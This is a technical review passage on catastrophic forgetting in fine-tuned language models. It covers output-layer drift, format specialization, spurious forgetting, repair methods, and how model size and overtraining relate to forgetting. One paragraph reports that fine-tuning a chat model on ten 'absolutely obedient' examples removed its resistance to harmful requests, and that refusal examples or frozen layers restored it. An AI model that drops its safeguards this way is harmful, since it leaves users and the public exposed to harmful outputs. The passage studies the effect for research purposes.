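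Han and colleagues tested where forgetting happens by freezing one group of weights at a time. They trained models on 40 million tokens of Korean and measured forgetting as the average rise in loss on English text and program code. In four models with separate input and output vectors, freezing the output weights with the smallest typical gradients reduced forgetting by 31% to 37%. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, which uses the same vectors for input and output, it reduced forgetting by 51%. None of the five models learned less Korean as a result. Freezing an equal number of weights in the layers between input and output reduced forgetting by at most 12%.

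Their remedy is to raise $\epsilon$ to 0.0001 for the output layer only. A weight with a steady gradient of 0.00000002, a typical size in these output layers, moves two thirds of a full step with the usual $\epsilon$ and about one five-thousandth of a step with the larger one. A weight with a steady gradient of 0.00005 still moves a third of a step, so the vectors of tokens common in the new text can still be trained.

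| Model | Rise in old loss, standard training | Rise in old loss, larger $\epsilon$ | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.664 | 0.373 | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.629 | 0.202 | 67.9% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 1.137 | 0.689 | 39.4% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.361 | 0.187 | 48.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.473 | 0.261 | 44.8% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.109 | 0.044 | 60.2% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.101 | 0.035 | 65.3% |

All seven models learned Korean at least as well as with standard training. But the result for Pythia-410M is uncertain. With six random seeds instead of three, the reduction in forgetting was 32.7% and the model learned 7% less. An eighth model, Pythia-160M, collapsed at its best learning rate for Korean, and the larger $\epsilon$ made its forgetting worse. At a tenth of that rate, the larger $\epsilon$ removed 73% of the forgetting.

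LoRA normally leaves the output layer frozen, so training that layer is another way to check the explanation. When Han and colleagues trained the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B alongside LoRA, the rise in old loss jumped from 0.12 to 2.82. With the larger $\epsilon$, the rise was 0.25. LoRA used ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning, so the size of the jump is specific to that setting.

A developer can estimate the risk of forgetting before training by counting tokens. Han and colleagues computed the share of positions in the old text whose correct token appears fewer than 1,000 times in the new data. For the Pythia models, this share was 34% when the new data was mathematics, 56% when it was code and 63% when it was Korean, and forgetting increased in the same order. The share can be used to rank datasets by how much forgetting they will cause in a given model, but not to predict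 the amount.

The output layer contributes much less to forgetting when the new data use familiar vocabulary. On English instructions, the larger $\epsilon$ removed only 6% to 15% of the forgetting in three models, compared with 30% to 43% on Korean instructions. More of the forgetting on English instructions came from the layers below. Freezing the feed-forward parts of those layers, which process each token's vector separately, removed 28% to 45% of it, but the models learned 4% to 15% less. Much ordinary fine-tuning teaches new tasks in a language the model already knows, so changing the output layer won't be enough there.

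### Repairing the vectors afterwards

If the damage is in the output vectors, it should be possible to repair them after training, which Han and colleagues tried to do. Movement in one common direction accounted for 66% to 81% of the squared movement of absent tokens' vectors in the three models examined. Subtracting some of this common movement reversed at most 4.6% of the forgetting, and subtracting all of it damaged what the models had learned of Korean. Resetting whole vectors to their original values did no better.

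The rest of the movement was useful: when the researchers removed it and kept the common drift, forgetting grew by a factor of 1.6 to 2.4. They conclude that the vectors adjust during training to partly compensate for the drift, so a later edit either destroys that compensation or leaves it with nothing to correct. Moving all of a model's weights part of the way back to their original values recovered much more, up to 81% in Qwen2.5-0.5B, but by then the model had lost 30% of its new learning.

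This seems to conflict with the probe experiments, in which a new output layer restored most of the lost accuracy. The results probably differ because a probe learns its vectors from the full set of old examples and can fit them to the current representations, whereas Han and colleagues edited the vectors without any old text. A developer who still has the old data can retrain the output layer. Without that data, preventing the drift during training works far better than reversing it afterward.

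## Whether forgotten knowledge is erased or only out of reach

Like BERT classifiers, text-generating models can lose access to knowledge they still hold. They may answer in the wrong form or favor other answers over the right one. To distinguish this from erasure, researchers have checked whether the old answers come back when they retrain a model briefly, undo part of its weight changes, or keep training it.

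### Answering every question with "True"

In *Two-Stage LLM Fine-Tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned mT5 XXL, a multilingual model with 13 billion weights, on the sentence-pair task RTE, with "True" and "False" as the only answers. During training, they also tested it on trivia questions, each preceded by one worked example. After 300 steps, 90% of its trivia answers were "True" or "False". After 500 steps, so were more than 99% of its answers when asked to translate English into German.

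They call this format specialization. To test whether the model learns the format before the content, they shuffled the RTE labels, which left only the format to learn, and compared the gradients on shuffled and correct labels for the same texts. At the first step the two gradients pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity close to 1, but after 400 steps the similarity was about 0.2.

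The remedy, ProMoT, has two stages. First, the developer freezes the model and trains only a soft prompt, a short series of adjustable vectors placed before the input. The soft prompt should learn the format. Then the developer freezes the soft prompt and trains the model with it in place. For tasks with a different format, the developer removes the prompt. The scores below are out of 100, but the measures differ between rows.

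| Test | Before fine-tuning | Standard fine-tuning | ProMoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 47.7 | 92.1 | 92.8 |
| Trivia questions | 17.6 | 0.2 | 17.6 |
| Questions from web searches | 9.7 | 0.1 | 11.1 |
| English–German translation | 4.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| News summaries | 6.4 | 0.0 | 7.0 |

Training the soft prompt and the model in separate stages is essential. When Wang and colleagues trained them together, the trivia score was only 0.8. The translation and summarization results are weaker evidence because the model was poor at both tasks to begin with. ProMoT prevents the loss instead of reversing it, so it shows that learning RTE need not destroy trivia knowledge, but not that the model still had that knowledge after standard fine-tuning.

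### A recovery test with invented people

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, which introduced the term "spurious forgetting". They invented 200,000 people with six attributes each, such as a birth city and an employer. They pretrained a model on descriptions of 100,000 of these people, fine-tuned it to answer questions about them, and then fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% in the first 150 of 62,500 steps of training on the new ones.

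At many points during training, they retrained a copy of the model for one epoch on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. The attributes were invented, so training on one half should not reveal the answers to the other, and a model that had lost the facts would score close to zero. Accuracy after retraining stayed near 100% during the collapse and was still 96% at the end. This is stronger evidence of retention than most probes provide, but the retraining used a lot of data, half of the questions about 100,000 people.

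Zheng and colleagues conclude that the model had kept its knowledge but lost its "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to the task. At the start of training on new people, the gradients for old and new questions pointed in opposite directions. The first 150 steps changed the weights along nearly the same directions as the earlier question training had, which suggests that these steps were undoing that training. Later steps changed the weights along different directions, especially in the bottom layers. The researchers therefore tried freezing those layers, including the input vectors.

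| Training on the new people | Old questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 11.2% | 99.9% |
| Best of four other methods | 22.6% | 99.4% |
| Bottom seven layers frozen, training stopped early | 44.2% | 99.9% |
| Replay of 20% of the old data | 76.9% | 99.9% |

The second row includes only settings that kept accuracy on new questions above 99%. Freezing quadrupled accuracy on the old questions, but the model still missed more than half of them, even though retraining after ordinary fine-tuning could recover almost all the facts.

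Fine-tuning can remove a behavior and restore it just as quickly. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that cast it as an absolutely obedient assistant cut its score for resisting harmful requests from 100% to zero. Fine-tuning it on ten harmful requests paired with refusals brought the score back to about 99%. Ten examples are unlikely to teach everything that the original safety training did, so the model had probably kept most of what it learned from that training.

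Freezing the bottom six layers during the obedience training reduced the success rate of harmful requests from 99.8% to 1.2%, though the frozen model may have learned less from the ten examples. On a sequence of eight varied tasks, freezing three layers raised the average score from 47.4 to 53.2. Freezing was riskier when the new data contained new facts. In a sequence of factual edits, freezing one layer after the first task raised the success rate from 62.5% to 70.9%, but freezing six from the start lowered it to 51.5%.

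### Forgetting that reverses itself

Old facts can also return without any retraining on old data. In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) pretrained a small transformer on two groups of 2,000 invented people, A and B. They randomly split the possible answers for each attribute in half, with one half for each group. If Boston was in group A's half and Oslo was in group B's, someone in group A might come from Boston but never from Oslo. They then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from group B's half.

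Recall of group A dropped to 12%, rose again while the model kept training on the new people alone, and then slowly declined. In a second transformer, which had the usual feed-forward layers that the first lacked, recall of A fell to 53% by step 30, recovered to 93% and later fell to 75%. Recall of group B barely changed while recall of A collapsed. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of both groups declined slowly, without a collapse.

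### How a shared shift hides old facts

Palit and colleagues reproduced all three phases in a much smaller network, an associative memory that maps a key (who or what a fact is about) to a value (the answer). The key of fact $i$ is

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

where $\mu$ is a vector that all keys share, $e_i$ is a random vector specific to the fact, and $\alpha$ controls how similar the keys are. In a language model, the shared part might come from a common phrase such as "The hometown of". The network multiplies the key by a weight matrix to get an internal vector $h_i = W_1k_i$, rescales this vector to a fixed length (normalization), and multiplies it by a second matrix to get a score for each answer. The standard setup has $\alpha = 0.5$, 32 possible answers in two halves, and 128 facts in each of the groups A, B and new.

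When the network trains on a new fact, the vector of every other fact moves in proportion to the dot product of the two keys. Random vectors with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so this dot product is close to $\alpha$ for any pair of keys. Each old vector therefore moves at a rate of about

$$\dot{h}_{\text{old}} \approx -\alpha\,\bar{\delta}$$

where $\bar{\delta}$ is the average, over the new facts, of the gradient of the loss with respect to their vectors. Most of what distinguishes one new fact from another cancels out in this average. What remains is the pressure they have in common, which at first is to choose answers from the second half.

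This common pressure acts on every vector with weight $\alpha = 0.5$. A new fact's error acts on its own vector with a weight of only 1/128, so the network learns the right half long before it learns the individual answers.

The shared shift makes old facts inaccessible without erasing the differences between them. In this invented example, an old fact's vector has an individual part of length 1 and a shared shift of length $s$. Before normalization, the individual part adds 4 to the correct answer's score and 2 to the score of a wrong answer in the same half, while the shift adds $4s$ to the scores of answers in the other half. Normalization then divides all these contributions by $\sqrt{1+s^2}$.

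| Shared shift $s$ | Correct old answer | Wrong answer, same half | Answers in the other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 3.58 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| 1 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 1.79 | 0.89 | 3.58 |

At $s = 2$ the network gives a wrong answer, but the correct one still scores higher than its rival in the same half. If the shift shrinks back to 0.5, the network answers correctly again. The same happened in the real experiments. At the lowest point, the associative memory recalled 17% of the facts in group A but still ranked the correct answer first within its half for 93% of them. For the first transformer, the figures were 12% and 86%.

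### Why the shift shrinks again

Normalization causes the recovery because, at a fixed length, a larger shared part leaves less room for the individual part. Palit and colleagues derived an approximate equation for the growth of the shift:

$$\dot{s} = \alpha\sqrt{d}\;\frac{\sigma\,(\sigma\gamma_{\text{sh}} - s\,\gamma_{\text{ind}})}{(s^2+\sigma^2)^{3/2}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of dimensions and $\sigma$ the length of the individual part. The margin $\gamma_{\text{sh}}$ measures how strongly the shared direction favors the correct new answers over the network's current predictions, and $\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ measures the same for the individual parts of the new facts' vectors.

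At first the individual parts point to wrong answers, so $\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ is negative. The shift grows because it weakens the effect of these misleading parts, which lowers the loss. Meanwhile $\gamma_{\text{sh}}$ soon falls to almost zero, since the shared direction can select the right half but not the right answer within it. Once the network has learned the individual new facts, $\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ turns positive. The shift now weakens the effect of useful information, so training reduces it. The old facts share this direction, so their vectors move back too.

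Without normalization, the equation becomes $\dot{s} = \alpha\gamma_{\text{sh}}$. It has no term that reverses the shift, and in the experiment the old facts never recovered. When the keys were made less similar, or the new answers were drawn from both halves, forgetting was only gradual.

Recovery is incomplete even with normalization, because the force that shrinks the shift weakens as the errors on new facts disappear, and because the output weights keep some of their bias toward the new answers. Freezing those weights during fine-tuning raised recall after the recovery from 56% to 61%.

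### The slow damage to individual facts

The specific parts of any two keys overlap slightly by chance, so each new fact pushes each old vector a little differently. The equation for these movements has no term that reverses them, so they accumulate as long as the new facts produce errors. Each old fact drifts toward the answers of the new facts whose keys most resemble its own. When the associative memory got a fact from group A wrong, it gave the answer of the most similar new fact twice as often as the answer of a random new fact.

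Preventing the collapse does not prevent this erosion. When Palit and colleagues blocked all updates along the shared direction, recall never collapsed, but after 5,000 steps it was 45%, compared with 51% without the block. They also tested recall of the other old facts when 16 of the 128 were replayed. Replay raised the lowest recall from 17% to 50%, but final recall only from 54% to 62%. Replaying a few facts thus keeps the rest accessible during the collapse but does little to prevent their erosion.

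### Interventions on trained models

Palit and colleagues tested the explanation in their transformers by averaging the change in answer scores over all group A facts about the same attribute, then subtracting this average from each fact's scores. This removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. In the transformer with feed-forward parts, recall at the lowest point rose from 53% to 99%.

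The first transformer reached its lowest point between step 34 and step 100, depending on the learning rate and batch size. By then it had always learned between 36% and 44% of the new facts, as expected if recovery depends on learning them. Higher learning rates made the collapse deeper, so some of the forgetting they cause may be reversible.

A model pretrained on real text was a harder test, because the researchers could not choose how similar its keys were. They used OLMo 2 1B and 422 real-world facts, of which it recalled 87%. They fine-tuned it in one run on invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities, citizenships and languages, and in another on real products whose manufacturers it could not name. None of the new answers began with the same token as an old answer.

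They then removed the largest singular component from the change in each of the model's 112 attention and feed-forward weight matrices. Any matrix is a sum of singular components, which are simple patterns that can be ranked by size. The largest one typically made up about 15% of the change's squared size.

| New facts | Step | Old facts | Old facts after the edit | New facts | New facts after the edit |
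|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

Removing a random pattern of the same size had no effect on the old facts. The edit also made the model lose many new facts, but it worked better than stopping training earlier. In the product run, the edited model recalled 79% of the old facts and 66% of the new ones. When the unedited model had learned 66% of the new facts, it recalled only 72% of the old ones.

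Recall recovered on its own only in the run with invented people. Palit and colleagues suggest that a product's name is a clue to its manufacturer, as a car model is to its carmaker, so the shared direction remains useful and training never removes the shift. They acknowledge that the two datasets differ in other ways and that they tested only one pretrained model.

Han and colleagues, by contrast, recovered almost nothing when they subtracted a common drift from output vectors. One likely reason Palit and colleagues succeeded is that they edited the layers below the output layer, where most of the shift arises.

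### Repairing a finished model

In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) repair a fine-tuned model using only its weights and those of the original model. Their method, DG-Hard, also splits the change in each weight matrix into singular components, but it keeps the largest and discards the rest as noise. For a square matrix, the cutoff is about 2.86 times the median component size. In one matrix, the method kept only 30 of 3,072 components.

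They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 4 billion weights and a Llama model with 3 billion separately on each of seven tasks, then ran nine other tests on each of the 14 fine-tuned models. Of the 126 scores, 30 fell by at least three points and 55 rose by at least three. They also compared DG-Hard with averaging the original and fine-tuned weights.

| Average result | DG-Hard | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|
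| Lost performance recovered | 80.9% | 76.3% |
| Gains on other tests kept | 73.1% | 55.8% |
| Score on the fine-tuning task kept | 97.3% | 97.5% |

Both methods recover most of the losses, and DG-Hard's main advantage is that it keeps more of the incidental gains. It takes at most three minutes on one graphics processor and needs no training data. Abro and Tahir trained each model with only one random seed, so the small differences in the table are uncertain.

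The most dramatic case is the Qwen model fine-tuned on multiple-choice medical questions. Its score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell from 93.0% to 1.1%. DG-Hard brought it back to 81.6%, and plain averaging to 85.9%. The damaged model still solved 26.4% of a set of harder math problems, down from 53.2%, so it had probably not lost the ability to do arithmetic. Training on multiple-choice answers may have changed how it responded.

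Palit and colleagues restored facts by removing the largest component, whereas Abro and Tahir restored abilities by keeping it, perhaps because the component contained different things in the two cases. In the associative memory, the largest component carried the common shift at the lowest point of the collapse, but hardly any of it by step 200, when removing the component no longer helped. Abro and Tahir repaired models after three full epochs, when the largest components probably carried mostly what the models had learned about the task.

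*HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the fine-tuned weights unchanged and attaches a small side network that corrects the model's final vectors. A gate is trained to turn the correction on when the prompt is a general question and off when it falls within the model's specialty. A second network generates the side network from a summary of how fine-tuning has changed the model's vectors on 150 general prompts.

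They tested the repair on six fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. It raised the average score on 15 general tests from about 82% of the original models' average to 93.4%. The repaired models kept 99.5% of their specialized performance.

Repairing one model takes less than a minute, but the side network then runs for every token the model outputs. Before any repairs, the developer also has to fine-tune nine versions of each base model, train a side network for each version over 1,500 steps, and train the generating network for another 3,000.

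HyperRepair gives weaker evidence on whether the abilities had survived, because the side networks learn from labeled examples, most of them from the training sets of the same 15 tests. One repaired Qwen model scored 70.4% on a science test where the original model scored 51.4%, so it must have learned something new. The repair restored code generation only in part. A Qwen model fine-tuned to recognize commands to a digital assistant fell from 63.8% to zero on one programming test, and the repair raised its score to 23.2%.

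### Signs of real erasure

The clearest sign of erasure in these experiments is the slow drift of individual facts. In the associative memory, Palit and colleagues removed exactly the part of the weight change that acts on the shared direction. This restored every old fact at the lowest point, but only 91% of them after about 1,000 steps. The 4% of answers that Zheng and colleagues could not recover by retraining may also be gone, but a failed recovery is weaker evidence than a successful one because another method might still find the fact. The case for erasure is stronger when a model has no spare capacity for new facts.

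The two repairs that edit weights are also weaker evidence of retention than they seem. Both move the model partway back toward its original weights, so some of the recovered knowledge may come from those weights rather than from the fine-tuned model. The recovery during continued training and the retraining test by Zheng and colleagues do not have this problem.

Results on invented facts only partly carry over to skills. A model can't work out one invented person's birthplace from another's, so a correct answer after retraining must come from memory. A skill such as arithmetic generalizes, so a few examples may either revive it or teach it again. The return of refusals after ten examples and the data-free recovery on GSM8K suggest that skills, too, can be hidden rather than erased. But the OLMo model did not recover when its new facts contained regularities, as most useful datasets do, so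 models may recover on their own less often in ordinary fine-tuning.

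## Model size, length of pretraining and spare capacity

Large models forget when they are fine-tuned, even though their billions of weights should have room for a few thousand new examples without losing what they learned in pretraining. Findings differ on whether large models forget less than small ones, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the studies measured. How much a model has already learned for its size also matters.

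### Larger models with more to lose

Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, found that larger pretrained models forget less. Most of their experiments used image classifiers with 5.7 to 86.7 million weights, pretrained on about 14 million labeled images. They fine-tuned each classifier on five classes of pictures, such as airplanes and cats, and then on five others, with a separate output layer for each task. While learning the second task, the smallest vision transformer (a transformer for images) lost about 6.5% in accuracy on the first, and the largest lost less than half a percent.

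Larger networks also learn the first task better, which might explain why they forget less. The researchers tested this by stopping the training of some pretrained networks early, when they were only as accurate on the first task as networks trained from random weights. The pretrained networks still forgot less, and the larger ones forgot least. Without pretraining, size made no clear difference to forgetting. The researchers suspect that pretraining helps by keeping the representations of different classes apart. In one network, the average overlap between classes from different tasks was 0.466 with pretraining and 0.907 without. Larger pretrained networks had less overlap than smaller ones.

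Their evidence on language models is weaker. They fine-tuned transformers with 57 million to 8.6 billion weights on movie reviews and then on Wikipedia, and the best combined accuracy on the two improved with size. But larger models predict most text better even before fine-tuning, and they did not repeat their check with equally accurate models.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, found the opposite. They fine-tuned four sizes of BLOOMZ, an instruction-tuned multilingual model, on five writing tasks in a row, including simplifying text and writing headlines. After each task they tested general abilities that the tasks did not teach. For each test, they averaged the relative loss over the $N = 5$ stages:

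$$FG = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{N}\frac{R_0-R_m}{R_0}\times 100\%$$

where $R_0$ is the original score and $R_m$ the score after task $m$. The table shows results on MMLU, a knowledge test with four options per question.

| Weights | Before | After five tasks | Average loss (FG) | Known before, without guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 27.2% | 23.8% | 9.5% | 2.9% |
| 1.7 billion | 28.7% | 24.5% | 10.7% | 5.0% |
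| 3 billion | 30.0% | 24.3% | 14.6% | 6.7% |
| 7.1 billion | 33.1% | 25.6% | 18.4% | 10.8% |

The last column corrects for lucky guesses with the formula used by Harmon and colleagues, which turns a score of $a$ on questions with $k$ options into $(ka-1)/(k-1)$. The corrected score is the most a model can lose by forgetting.

All four models ended near 25%, the score expected from guessing. Each had lost nearly everything the test could detect, so the largest model lost the most because it started with the highest score. Luo and colleagues suggest this explanation, and it also fits their test of social bias, on which larger models did not start with consistently higher scores and the changes did not grow with size.

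The results were different for reading comprehension, where the models started further above chance. The smallest model fell from 36.8% to 27.3% and the largest from 48.8% to 33.1%. The largest lost more points, but after correcting for lucky guesses with the same formula, it kept about a third of its original score, while the smallest kept about a fifth.

The two studies are not directly comparable, because Ramasesh and colleagues mostly tested a task the model had just learned, while Luo and colleagues tested abilities from pretraining and earlier instruction tuning. When Ramasesh and colleagues tested their image networks on the pretraining task, the losses were much larger. After fine-tuning on pictures of house numbers, the largest vision transformer fell from 47.7% to 30.2% and the smallest from 27.2% to 0.9%. Among their ResNets, an older type of image network, the largest fell from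 44.6% to 0.3% and the smallest from 37.9% to almost zero. The largest ResNet lost more points than the smallest, as the largest BLOOMZ did.

Later studies of language models mostly find that larger ones forget less. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights forgot substantially less than the version with 0.5 billion when fine-tuned on some language pairs and tested on others. It also reports that training on 12,000 sentences per language pair changed most scores very little, while training on 1.2 million caused severe forgetting. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) also finds that larger models retain more, while small ones can lose up to 80% of the progress they made in pretraining. In the models tested by Thede and colleagues, forgetting of mathematics was worst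 in the small and medium models, but forgetting of programming showed no clear trend with size.

Models of the same size can also differ in how much they forget. In the experiments by Luo and colleagues, LLaMA-7B's score on MMLU fell from 37.3% to 24.1%. The score of Alpaca, the same model after instruction tuning on 52,000 examples, fell less, from 39.3% to 29.9%.

### When more pretraining makes fine-tuning worse

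For a fixed computing budget, a common rule is to pretrain on about 20 tokens of text per weight. Developers now use far more, because further training keeps improving small models, which cost less to run. Meta trained Llama-3-8B, for example, on 15 trillion tokens, almost 1,900 per weight.

This extra pretraining can make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) call the effect "catastrophic overtraining" in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They took versions of OLMo-1B saved at successive points in pretraining and fine-tuned each on conversations with an assistant, using the learning rate that worked best on the new task. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion version on AlpacaEval, a test of responses to instructions, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions. It had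 been the best version before fine-tuning, but afterwards it did about as well overall as one pretrained on only 1.5 trillion tokens.

When the researchers instead trained OLMo-1B to answer questions about images, longer pretraining kept improving that skill. But the fine-tuned model got worse at some older tasks, including PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning.

OLMo models with 7 billion weights did not show the effect when pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is only about 430 tokens per weight, compared with 3,000 for OLMo-1B, so they may not have reached the point where the effect begins. Ramasesh and colleagues found that their image networks forgot less the longer they were pretrained.

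The OLMo versions also differed in learning rate, which fell during the single pretraining run that produced them. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues pretrained small models of 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. They then fine-tuned the models at a fixed learning rate. The longer a model had been pretrained, the more fine-tuning harmed its predictions of ordinary web text.

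Choosing the best learning rate for fine-tuning each model helped only in some cases. For models with 30 million weights, very long pretraining still led to worse predictions of web text after fine-tuning on four of the six datasets, and to worse results on the new task for two of the six.

### Full models and fragile models

The harm from overtraining has two main explanations. The model may have no spare capacity, so that it has to overwrite old information to store anything new. Or its weights may have become more sensitive, so that the same change to them does more damage.

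Springer and colleagues added random noise to the weights of pretrained models and found that the same amount of noise did more damage the longer a model had been pretrained. This is direct evidence that longer pretraining makes models more sensitive to changes in their weights. Noise contains nothing to learn, so a lack of spare capacity can't explain the damage.

They explain this with a simple two-layer linear network that learns the patterns in its data one by one, strongest first. Learning a pattern of strength $\sigma_n$ lowers the loss by $\sigma_n^2$. But the network now has one more pattern that noise can disturb, which adds $2d\gamma^2\sigma_n$ to the loss, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $\gamma^2$ the variance of the noise. The loss of the noisy network therefore changes by about

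$$\left(2d\gamma^2-\sigma_n\right)\sigma_n$$

Suppose that $2d\gamma^2 = 0.5$:

| Strength of the pattern | Gain from learning it | Added damage from noise | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.00 | 1.00 | −3.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.10 | +0.06 |

Every pattern is worth learning unless noise is added to the weights. In that case, learning the weak patterns late in pretraining does more harm than good, and the harm starts to outweigh the good earlier when the noise is stronger. Fine-tuning changes the weights less randomly than noise does, but Springer and colleagues proved a similar result for fine-tuning in the same network, provided the new task differs enough from the old one.

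The two explanations overlap, because a model that has stored more patterns in its weights also has more that a disturbance can damage.

### The learning rate in pretraining

Rofin and colleagues trace the growing sensitivity to the drop in the learning rate late in pretraining. Near a minimum with curvature $\lambda$, a step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1-\eta\lambda$. If $\eta\lambda$ is greater than 2, each step overshoots the minimum and ends farther away. A high learning rate therefore keeps the weights out of sharply curved regions, and lowering it lets them in. The limit on curvature is $2/\eta$, which is 10,000 at a learning rate of 0.0002 and 100,000 at 0.00002. Language models are normally trained with a version of Adam, so this exact limit doesn't apply to them.

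The researchers estimated curvature by adding slight noise to the weights and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. In the five models they examined, curvature rose as the learning rate fell. SmolLM3, with 3 billion weights, and Apertus, with 8 billion, were the most informative because their developers had kept the rate constant for most of pretraining. Curvature stayed flat until the rate began to fall, then rose sharply. Forgetting in SmolLM3 after 500 steps of fine-tuning also jumped at that point in pretraining.

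This timing suggests that the falling learning rate causes the sensitivity, but a direct test did not confirm it. Rofin and colleagues continued SmolLM3's pretraining for 2,000 steps, once at a constant rate and once with the rate falling to zero over the second half. Curvature was similar in both runs and declined slightly. They suspect that the run was too short or that their substitute training text affected the result. Springer and colleagues' experiments also suggest that the final rate isn't the whole explanation, because all their small models ended at zero and the longer-trained ones were still more fragile. However, a longer schedule also includes more steps at low rates, which may account for some of that difference.

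In a more controlled comparison, *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) pretrained models with 6 million weights at different learning rates until all had the same loss on English, then fine-tuned them until all had the same loss on Spanish. A high learning rate in pretraining and a low one in fine-tuning each reduced forgetting.

### English and Spanish in six million weights

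Marek and colleagues also tested whether a model can run out of room. They pretrained one model with 6 million weights on 20 tokens per weight, about 120 million in total, and another of the same size on 17,000 per weight, about 100 billion. They then fine-tuned both on Spanish while penalizing changes in their earlier predictions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{Spanish}} + \lambda\sum_x p_{\text{old}}(x)\log\frac{p_{\text{old}}(x)}{p_{\text{new}}(x)}$$

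Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, not a curvature. The sum is the KL divergence, which measures how far the new model's next-token probabilities, $p_{\text{new}}$, have moved from those of a frozen copy of the pretrained model, $p_{\text{old}}$. If the pretrained model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and the new model gives them 0.5 each, the divergence is 0.19. If the probabilities haven't changed, it is zero.

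The program computes the penalty on text that the frozen copy generates. It gives the copy a start-of-document marker, then repeatedly samples the next token from the copy's probabilities. Because the model learned to imitate its pretraining text, these samples resemble that text, so the developer does not need to have kept any of it. Training on the samples with the ordinary loss would push the weights in the same direction on average, but the KL penalty gives a less noisy signal because it compares the probabilities of all possible tokens.

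The model pretrained on 20 tokens per weight improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The other model could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English, and the strength of the penalty determined how much worse.

English and Spanish texts are different inputs, so a network with spare capacity can change its predictions for one language without changing them for the other. The penalty favors weight changes that lower the loss on Spanish and leave the English predictions unchanged. In a model with no spare capacity, few such changes remain, so lowering one part of the loss tends to raise the other. When Marek and colleagues trained small models on mixtures of English and Spanish until they stopped improving, none achieved a low loss on both languages, which suggests that 6 million weights are too few to model both well.

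They cite estimates that language models can store 2 to 4 bits of information per weight. A model with 6 million weights could therefore store 12 to 24 million bits, or 1.5 to 3 megabytes. That is 0.1 to 0.2 bits per training token for the model pretrained on less text, and only about 0.0001 to 0.0002 for the other. Neither can store its text word for word, but the second was pretrained on 850 times as much text.

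Suppose a new dataset requires a million bits of storage (an invented figure). A model with 6 million weights that is already full would have to overwrite 4% to 8% of what it stores. A model with 8 billion weights can hold 16 to 32 billion bits, so even if full it would need to overwrite at most about 0.006%. Fine-tuning may damage far more than that minimum, since it can overwrite useful information while leaving spare capacity unused.

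### Size compared with a penalty

To see how size and pretraining interact, Marek and colleagues fine-tuned many small models toward the same target loss on Spanish. All of them reached the target with a weak penalty, but they forgot a lot of English. They forgot less when the penalty was strong, although the smallest and most heavily pretrained models then failed to reach the target within 100 epochs. Among models with the same initial loss on English, the larger ones forgot less. Matching the initial loss avoids the problem in the BLOOMZ comparison, where larger models had more performance to lose.

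The KL penalty reduced forgetting much more than extra size did. In another set of experiments, the researchers pretrained models on educational web text and fine-tuned them on mathematics. Larger models again forgot less at a given pretraining loss, but the penalty removed most of the forgetting at nearly every size. This suggests that large models may have enough capacity to keep their old predictions but still forget because ordinary fine-tuning does not train them to keep those predictions.

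Protecting old predictions also saves training time. Lowering the learning rate reduces forgetting, but Marek and colleagues found that below a certain point, halving the rate only doubled the number of steps needed. With replay, they could keep forgetting low even at a high learning rate.

They also compared the penalty with LoRA, which trains a small correction to fixed weights. In a model with 205 million weights fine-tuned on 10 million tokens of mathematics, LoRA learned less than ordinary fine-tuning and forgot more. Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, also found severe forgetting with LoRA in Qwen models, even though they trained a number of weights equal to less than 0.5% of each model's total. They point out that adding the small correction to the original model can still change every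 weight.

But LoRA does not always forget more. Thede and colleagues found that smaller corrections preserved general abilities better but learned less of the legal material. Marek and colleagues used the same low learning rate for every method, which may have put LoRA at a disadvantage because it often needs a higher rate.

### From small models to larger ones

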